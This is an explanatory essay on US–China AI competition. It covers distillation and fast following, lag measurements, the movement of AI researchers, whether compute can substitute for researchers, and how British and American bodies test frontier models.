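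Copying an advance is easier than making it first. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's version scored about 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the compute. Sometimes developers only need to know that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months.

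But copying takes time, and a follower that learns a new method the day it is released may need three months to train a model with it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. The leaders also copy the followers, whose methods are often easier to find because they publish more of them.

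Chinese developers have done original work on efficiency. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes three of their main techniques:

- A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, a word or piece of a word. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time.
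- In standard attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so long texts become expensive. DeepSeek's sparse attention compares it with only some of them, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has adopted the method.
- Quantisation stores parameters as less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, though the model may get slightly worse.

Mixture-of-experts models and quantisation save memory or arithmetic when a model runs, which is useful in a country short of fast memory chips. American developers use them too, so they narrow the gap only where Chinese developers apply them earlier or more thoroughly.

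Open-weight releases save followers even more work. A developer can start from another company's published parameters and skip the first and most expensive stage of training, as DeepSeek did when it built small reasoning models on top of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Users also benefit. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

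### What distillation can and cannot do

Distillation, in which a follower collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, attracts the most political attention. It spares the follower the expensive trial and error that the leader needed to find good answers. Distillation in the original, stricter sense also uses the probabilities the stronger model gave to every possible next token, which outsiders usually cannot get.

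Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If we guess that each exchange used 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil its R1 model into smaller ones.

DeepSeek's results show that the benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 97.3 per cent on MATH, an easier set of problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, nearly as many as R1 uses at a time, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME and 94.3 per cent on MATH. One with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent on AIME but 83.9 per cent on MATH, so judging it by MATH alone would understate how far it trails R1.

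Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, partly because of distillation. Under the delay formula, if distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage to threefold, the delay falls from 11 months to 5.

Distillation also doesn't replace the follower's own training. To reason well over many kinds of problem, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so the follower still needs the compute and automatic tests for that. Chan accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but thinks they do not fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as real. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, similarly argues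 that distillation mostly shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and one near the frontier.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Share prices of American technology companies fell sharply a week later, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. Many news reports said that DeepSeek had built the model for less than $6 million.

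That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of computing it had used on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. According to the report, this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also left out staff, the cost of buying the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Since developers use most of their compute for experiments, the full cost of getting to R1 was certainly several times higher.

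The training run was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, although it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Part of the difference is that DeepSeek trained its model later, with newer methods. R1's performance also fitted the usual pattern, with a score of about 139 on the ECI, between o1-mini at 137 and o1 at 143.

DeepSeek also depended on American hardware, the H800, a chip Nvidia altered for the Chinese market. Its success is therefore poor evidence that China can do without Nvidia, and weak evidence against the later, tighter export controls. R1 may also have mattered less in practice than the reaction to it suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding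 tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. The claim about R1 is too sweeping, but the contrast shows that a model can be close on benchmarks long before businesses find it useful.

### How far behind the followers are

To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one ECI point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

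More recent figures compare open-weight with closed models. They are a reasonable guide to how far China lags, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, although Alibaba keeps its best ones closed.

| Epoch AI's comparison | Period or publication date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
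| Open-weight behind closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is low partly because it counts statistical ties as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate the best score has risen since September 2024, 14 points a year.

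New models arrive in jumps, which distorts both measurements. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The best American model was then 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, although Kimi K2.6 still matched a model from November. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 suggests fitting smooth curves to both groups. The lag looks too short when measured from the nearest better model and too long when measured from the nearest worse one.

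Public benchmarks probably understate how far behind the followers are, since the followers may tune their models to these tests more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, from the team behind WeirdML, a benchmark with private tasks, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private testing can also overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

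### Why a gap of 2.7 per cent can also be right

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 gives a very different impression. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that it puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Stanford's comparison uses Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer the higher-rated model:

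chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The top ratings are around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the American model should win about 56 per cent of the votes. The percentage itself means little, because adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6 per cent.

A 56 per cent win rate on Arena can correspond to several months of progress. Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini at about that rate, though the two are more than 4 points apart on the ECI, or nearly four months of progress at the recent pace. Most people ask Arena's models questions that both can answer well, so their votes reflect differences in style as much as in ability. Harder benchmarks and longer tasks show the difference in ability more clearly.

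### What a lag is worth

A lag of a few months matters more when models are improving quickly. One common way to track improvement is to measure the longest task a model can usually complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every D months, a follower that is L months behind has the ability the leader had L months ago. The leader has since gone through L ÷ D doublings, so

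leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(L/D)

Suppose the length of the tasks AI models can do doubles every four months. If the leader's model can do tasks that take a human 16 hours, the follower's model can do 8-hour tasks if it is four months behind and 4-hour tasks if it is eight months behind. If the doubling time falls to two months, a four-month lag means the leader's model can do tasks four times as long as the follower's.

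Lyptus Research found that the length of offensive hacking tasks AI models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, so the leading models could handle tasks about twice as long. Extra compute made a bigger difference than that lag. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. A country with a slightly weaker model could therefore compensate by using more compute on each task, provided it had enough chips to do so for many tasks at once.

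### Whether fast following will last

How long followers can stay close behind is one of the main uncertainties in AI strategy. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser until 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the American government, treated it as an open question in their January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The essay sets out eight possible futures, depending on whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

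Sullivan and Feldman argue that if AI advances are easy to copy, a country gains more from spreading its systems through its own economy and abroad than from a short lead, and export controls lose much of their value. Investors may also stop paying for expensive breakthroughs that rivals can reproduce within months. If advances are hard to copy, early gains can compound, and protecting chips, model weights and know-how becomes far more important. Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to prepare for both possibilities and to track how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities.

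*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly close the gap to the frontier within months. This dynamic gives countries without frontier developers access to strong AI, and Späth calls it the great equaliser, "for now". He thinks its future depends on a contest between firms that want to protect their best models and others that try to reproduce them cheaply.

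The leaders can extend their lead in several ways. They can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers, which leaves followers with weaker models to learn from. American companies also want Washington to act against distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). A bigger threat to the followers is that the gap in compute may grow, since American companies are building data centres that contain millions of chips. The leaders can also run more AI models to speed up their own research, an effect that Epoch AI described in April as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may actually be widening. Followers could also lose a quick way to catch up if Chinese developers stop publishing their weights.

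Sequoia Capital doubts that enforcement will end distillation, particularly if a state supports it, because every new American model gives Chinese developers a better one to learn from. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the leaders' protection from competitors is shrinking. Much of the improvement now comes from further training after a model's release, which costs less than building a new one. Epoch AI thinks China's lag is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is less certain about the longer run.

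Recent changes in the lag are too small and inconsistent to settle the matter. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was three months in the period before October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag on hacking tasks had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7. A better test would measure the lag in the same way, on the same private tasks, for several years. If the lag stayed the same while the American advantage in compute grew, the case that copying is easy would be much stronger. If the lag grew along with that advantage, Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead would look more plausible, although tighter enforcement against smuggling or distillation could also lengthen the lag.

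The time open developers take to match the next breakthrough may be more informative than their average lag. The WeirdML team's *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that they needed more than a year to match GPT-4 but only four months to produce a good reasoning model. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its measured lag does not predict how soon open models will match them. At the usual pace, open models would catch up around the end of 2026. A delay of more than a year, especially for abilities the leaders had kept from the public, would be strong evidence that fast following has begun to fail.

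## How researchers and engineers become national advantage

A country can copy another's method only if it has people who can make it work. Captain Dotterrer argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that ideas spread quickly, while the skill of fitting a model to a particular job stays with the people and organisations that learned it. A country's universities train researchers, some of whom leave while others arrive from abroad. Its laboratories hire the best people they can attract, and those people develop know-how, much of it never written down, that they use to build better models.

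Americans for Responsible Innovation sorts the staff who matter most into four groups. Research scientists think of new methods, research engineers write the software for testing them quickly, data centre engineers keep large clusters working, and product engineers turn a model into something people can use. Most published counts cover authors of papers, so they measure research scientists better than they measure the other three groups.

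### Graduates and papers

Counts of doctorates, whether total or per person, are not much help in judging a country's strength in frontier AI, because a strong laboratory needs few people. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a projection for 2025 of 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in China and roughly 40,000 in the United States, which trains about twice as many per person. DeepSeek's papers have roughly 200 authors, equal to about a quarter of 1 per cent of one year's Chinese doctorates.

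Stanford HAI gauges the quality of countries' AI research by their contributions to each year's 100 most-cited AI papers. Researchers in the United States contributed to 64 of these papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 34 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

This measure increasingly leaves out the people who build frontier models. Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, although industry's share of notable new models kept growing. By this measure, a laboratory that stops publishing its best work appears to have lost its researchers.

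### MacroPolo's talent tracker

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, produced the best-known measure of where top researchers work. It traced where a sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and where they worked. American institutions employed 59 per cent of them in 2019 and 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Fewer researchers were moving between countries.

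Even with a falling share, the United States gained top researchers if the total number grew by more than 40 per cent in those three years. Conference authors also differ enormously in influence, so an author list is only a rough guide to who the top researchers are. The newest data come from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tracker misses nearly all of the hiring boom that followed.

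### What fell by 89 per cent

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of the 2026 AI Index.

The headline probably describes net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, though most readers would take it as a count of arrivals. Stanford's Index shows net flow but has no separate series for arrivals. American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025.

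A country's net gain of researchers can fall sharply even when arrivals stay the same. Suppose 500 researchers move to the United States each month and 264 leave, for a net gain of 236. If departures rise to 474, the net gain drops to 26, a fall of 89 per cent.

The data come from Zeki, a company that follows about 658,000 people with a record of AI research, datasets or models. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki covers 21 countries but not China, so a researcher who returns to China may never be counted as a departure. When a career history has a gap, Zeki assumes that the person still lives in the last known place. People are often slow to update their profiles, so the data probably miss many arrivals and departures in 2025. In a country that normally gains people, these omissions push the net figure towards zero. Zeki smooths the series with a 12-month average, which doesn't correct for the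 missing moves.

If both percentages describe the same series, net flow in 2024 was still 55 per cent of its 2017 level, and about half of the total fall took place in the year with the least complete data.

The numbers are also small. If they are monthly, as the 12-month average suggests, a net gain of 26 comes to about 310 people a year. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and 50,460 in India, which has the next largest total. Even the 2022 peak would have added less than 2 per cent a year to the American total. A slower inflow would take many years to shrink that total much, but it could do harm sooner if the people who stayed away were among the best.

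Some news reports described a slower gain in researchers as a loss. Fortune (2026) correctly noted that more researchers still enter the United States than leave it, but SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* put the figure under the words "Foreign AI talent is leaving". Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that Zeki's 2025 analysis found arrivals equal to departures. That fits a net gain of 26, which is close to zero for a country of this size. The decline is probably real, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

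### Chinese researchers who stayed

Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 Chinese researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had worked at American universities or companies. By 2025, 87 were still doing research there. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, and that Sheehan found the result surprising.

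This is a loss of a little over 2 per cent a year. The sample is small, so if the hundred are typical of a larger group, the true share who stayed is probably between 79 and 92 per cent.

Returning researchers explain little of China's rise in the MacroPolo tracker. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites the original estimate that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent, most of them at American institutions. Even if all of them had worked in the United States and a tenth had gone home by 2022, China's share would have risen by about 3 percentage points, but it rose by 17. Most of the increase must have come from people who had never held a research job in the United States.

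The Carnegie follow-up cannot show whether the next generation of researchers is coming to the United States, because it covers only people who had settled there by 2019. American institutions depend on researchers from abroad. The Paulson Institute found that 38 per cent of their top AI researchers in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA. If the older researchers stay but fewer students follow them, the effect on these institutions will appear slowly.

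Government policy could put off foreign researchers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an American order of June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Under a lasting rule of this kind, foreign researchers would need a licence to use their own employer's newest model.

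### Who built DeepSeek

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. According to Dotterrer's summary, nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers had attended Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. He concludes that China can now produce frontier-quality research without depending on American universities.

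That slightly overstates what the numbers show. If almost half studied only in China, many of the others may have trained abroad, and they could have held the most important posts. Counting authors gives them all the same weight, and this list covers only one company. DeepSeek also used methods that Western researchers had published, so its staff's careers explain only part of its know-how. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that the United States could stop Chinese progress by closing its universities to Chinese students.

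### Does talent follow the chips?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the quality and quantity of a country's talent determine how well it uses its chips, electricity and data. DeepSeek's skilled team, for example, got more from weak chips than many people had expected. A small group of researchers can also change what other developers do, as the groups behind the Transformer and OpenAI's first reasoning models did.

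The usual reply is that talent follows compute and money. In MIT Technology Review (2024), AJ Cortese, one of the researchers behind MacroPolo's tracker, says that elite researchers generally want to work at the most cutting-edge places. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself lists access to advanced compute among the attractions of the United States. Chinese government programmes have offered signing bonuses of more than $400,000 along with housing, while American companies have allegedly offered bonuses of up to $100 million. Fortune puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, though that comparison leaves out state funding. Governments cannot match what these companies pay, which makes it harder to staff government testing bodies.

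The Zeki data suggest that fewer researchers moved to the United States in 2025, even though its share of the world's new computing power rose sharply that year. Chips and money therefore don't seem to be the whole explanation. Immigration rules, politics and better jobs at home seem to matter as well. Governments have more control over immigration rules than over where the most exciting laboratories are. They have also recruited scientists directly, as the United States did with German scientists after 1945.

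### Can computing power replace researchers?

If a laboratory can make up for missing researchers with more chips, talent matters less. If it can make up for missing chips with more researchers, export controls matter less. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the labour that goes into thinking. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight compute gets. The formula raises K and L to a power, takes the weighted average of the results and then reverses the power.

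The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a laboratory with too little of one gains little from more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

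The table uses invented values of σ and gives both inputs equal weight. The last column is for a hypothetical country with a seventh of its rival's compute, roughly China's position.

| σ | Relationship | Effect of 100 times the labour with the same compute | Labour needed to match a rival with seven times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 30 times the research effort | 2.6 times the rival's |
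| 1 | Borderline | 10 times | 7 times the rival's |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 times | No amount is enough |

In the bottom row, even unlimited labour would give the poorer country only 29 per cent of its rival's research effort. China's large supply of engineers could therefore make up for its shortage of chips or barely offset it, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

The same number affects how far AI models can speed up AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that an AI model can do everything a human researcher can. The labour available then becomes

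L = H + (A × K_inf) ÷ c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf the compute for inference, A the quality of the algorithms and c the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for better algorithms.

Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ. The constant θ scales the result, φ measures whether discoveries get easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. They ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, an outcome known as a software-only intelligence explosion.

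If compute and labour are substitutes, progress runs away when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If they are complements, the shortage of compute caps F however many AI researchers there are, so progress can run away only if φ alone is greater than 1. But then a constant number of human researchers could also have set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

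### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and compute at various times from 2014 to 2024. A company that minimises its costs should follow this rule:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant

Here w is the cost of an employee and r the price of compute. Plotting the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of w/r gives a line whose slope is σ. The estimate of σ from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, is 2.58, which makes compute and people strong substitutes.

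They then replaced K, the compute input, with the number of near-frontier experiments the company has enough compute to run, because a researcher working on a large model may need experiments of a similar size. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute, allowing for the possibility that researchers can learn from smaller tests. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that people and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

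The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If chips make computation ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Over this period the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were choosing it over people, which makes the two substitutes. If experiments were getting more expensive, the companies could not replace compute with people, which makes the two complements.

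The data do not show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This conflicts with Epoch AI's view that developers use most of their compute for experiments. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that a changing ratio could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong.

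The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier-experiment equation, once as a control and once inside the figure for research compute. The calculation therefore mostly tests whether headcounts moved with relative prices, which is weak evidence about what an experiment contributes.

The estimate that favours substitution is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which slightly favours complements, although they say it stayed above 1 in all their checks. It was 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the salaries.

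Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, asks whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, good researchers can accomplish a lot with few chips, but if the most important improvements show up only at full scale, researchers need the chips as well. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, knew of no good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other, but noted that inputs elsewhere in the economy often complement one another.

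### How much AI research AI models already do

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI models contributed no research labour before 2025. That assumption is no longer reasonable for the leading American laboratories. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

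OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These measures count the work AI models do, not how much faster research goes. Suppose a quarter of a project's working time falls to nothing and the rest takes as long as before. The project then moves at only 1.33 times its old pace, because people still have to do the other three-quarters. The gain could be larger if AI also helps with the rest, or smaller if people spend the time they save checking its work.

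An independent test suggests that judgement is harder to automate than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit OpenAI's account, in which people still choose what to work on.

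Even AI that could fully replace human researchers would run into physical limits. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and that training each new generation of models can take months. Forethought thinks developers could plausibly work around both limits, for instance with more efficient algorithms.

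For now, skilled people decide which experiments are worth running, and this is the best argument for putting talent first. If AI models take over that judgement as well, a country's number of researchers will depend largely on its inference compute and access to the best models. The United States currently leads in both. Woodward and Rogoyski already consider control over AI talent out of reach for most states without a frontier developer, but they recommend that those states keep training people.

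## What it takes for a government to test and understand AI systems

Some of the people a country trains will need to test AI systems rather than build them. A government without such people has to rely on what developers tell it or what another government chooses to share. Testing costs far less than training a frontier model, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, which a government can't simply buy.

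### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI was the only tester outside the United States to receive the model, and it published an evaluation within a week. The work involved steps common to most government evaluations.

Testers first need a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. The public version refuses many requests, and filters around it block others, so testing it measures the safeguards as well as the model's ability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when AISI and CAISI jointly assessed hacking skills in July 2026, they ran the American closed models with the outer safeguards switched off. Usually only the developer can supply such a version.

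Next, the testers decide which harm worries them, such as an unskilled criminal breaking into a company's network. Scale AI, which sells testing to developers and governments, argues in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that general benchmarks show whether a model is powerful but not whether it could help someone compromise a power grid. Security agencies know what such an attack involves and hold secret information that developers lack, so they can better judge which test results would indicate danger.

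The testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm. AISI gave Mythos two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model proves it has broken in by returning the text. In a multi-step simulation, the model has to move from machine to machine across a whole imitation network. One of AISI's simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

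A model given poor instructions or tools may fail at something it can do, so testers try to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, add software tools, allow more attempts and raise the limit on compute. Lyptus Research found with GPT-5.3 Codex that the compute limit matters a great deal. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

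Testers score the model by the number of steps it completes or the share of attempts that succeed. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If six succeed, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent. A hundred attempts would narrow the range to about 10 points either side. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack at about £65, so a hundred would have cost about £6,500.

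A model's success rate means little without a human baseline, which is the time or success rate of skilled people on the same task. Measuring the baseline can cost more than running the model. If three experts each earn £100 an hour, a baseline for one 20-hour task costs £6,000, and the testers also have to find three experts who are available for 20 hours.

Government testers publish some findings and report others only to the developer. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model. Publishing those weaknesses before they were fixed would have made them easier to exploit.

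Finally, someone has to act on the test results. AISI cannot block a release, so it depends on developers and other parts of government. The British Budget of October 2026 included £70 million for an NCSC centre to find and reduce weaknesses in the country's systems and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The US government acted more forcefully with its June licensing order, reportedly after someone had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's best models. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide, then restored international access to the more widely used one 19 days after the order, with tighter protections. A government that can choose only between a private warning and a worldwide shutdown will probably overreact to some test results and ignore others.

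### What the British and American testers have

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* gives a figure of £240 million in 2025, which is probably an allocation for several years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026. That would nearly triple AISI's budget if spent in one year, but it may be spread over several.

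CAISI, the American body, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as AISI. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the Trump administration ordered federal agencies in September to stop saying "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order for now defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one.

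Members of Congress from both parties want to spend more on CAISI. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. At a hearing described in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty", since private companies pay them more.

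CAISI's political position is as much of a problem as its budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* adds that the administration later asked its officials to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear politicians will tone down awkward findings. Supporters of the change think the centre may gain influence and money, and the White House blames poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The government can still use unpublished findings, but outsiders cannot check them.

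The published $10 million also leaves out secret work. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of models' hacking ability, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). If a model exceeds a secret threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer shares the model with selected "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The NSA's budget for this work is not public, so the gap between American and British spending may be much smaller than eight to one, or may not exist.

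Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. She proposes that government-funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, check the assessments. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

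### Access by consent and access by law

American and British testers get most of their access through voluntary agreements. The American testing body, CAISI, is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two earlier agreements also changed to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

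Other governments have chosen different mixtures of persuasion and law:

| Place | How the state gets to test or inspect models | What it can do if a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements with AISI | Nothing through AISI |
| United States | Voluntary agreements with CAISI and a voluntary classified assessment | Nothing under those schemes, though export law can restrict foreign access |
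| European Union | Legal duties on developers of general-purpose models | Fine them |
| China | Security assessment and registration of public chatbots and similar services | Refuse registration |
| Japan | Guidance and requests for information | Publicise the matter, but not penalise the firm |

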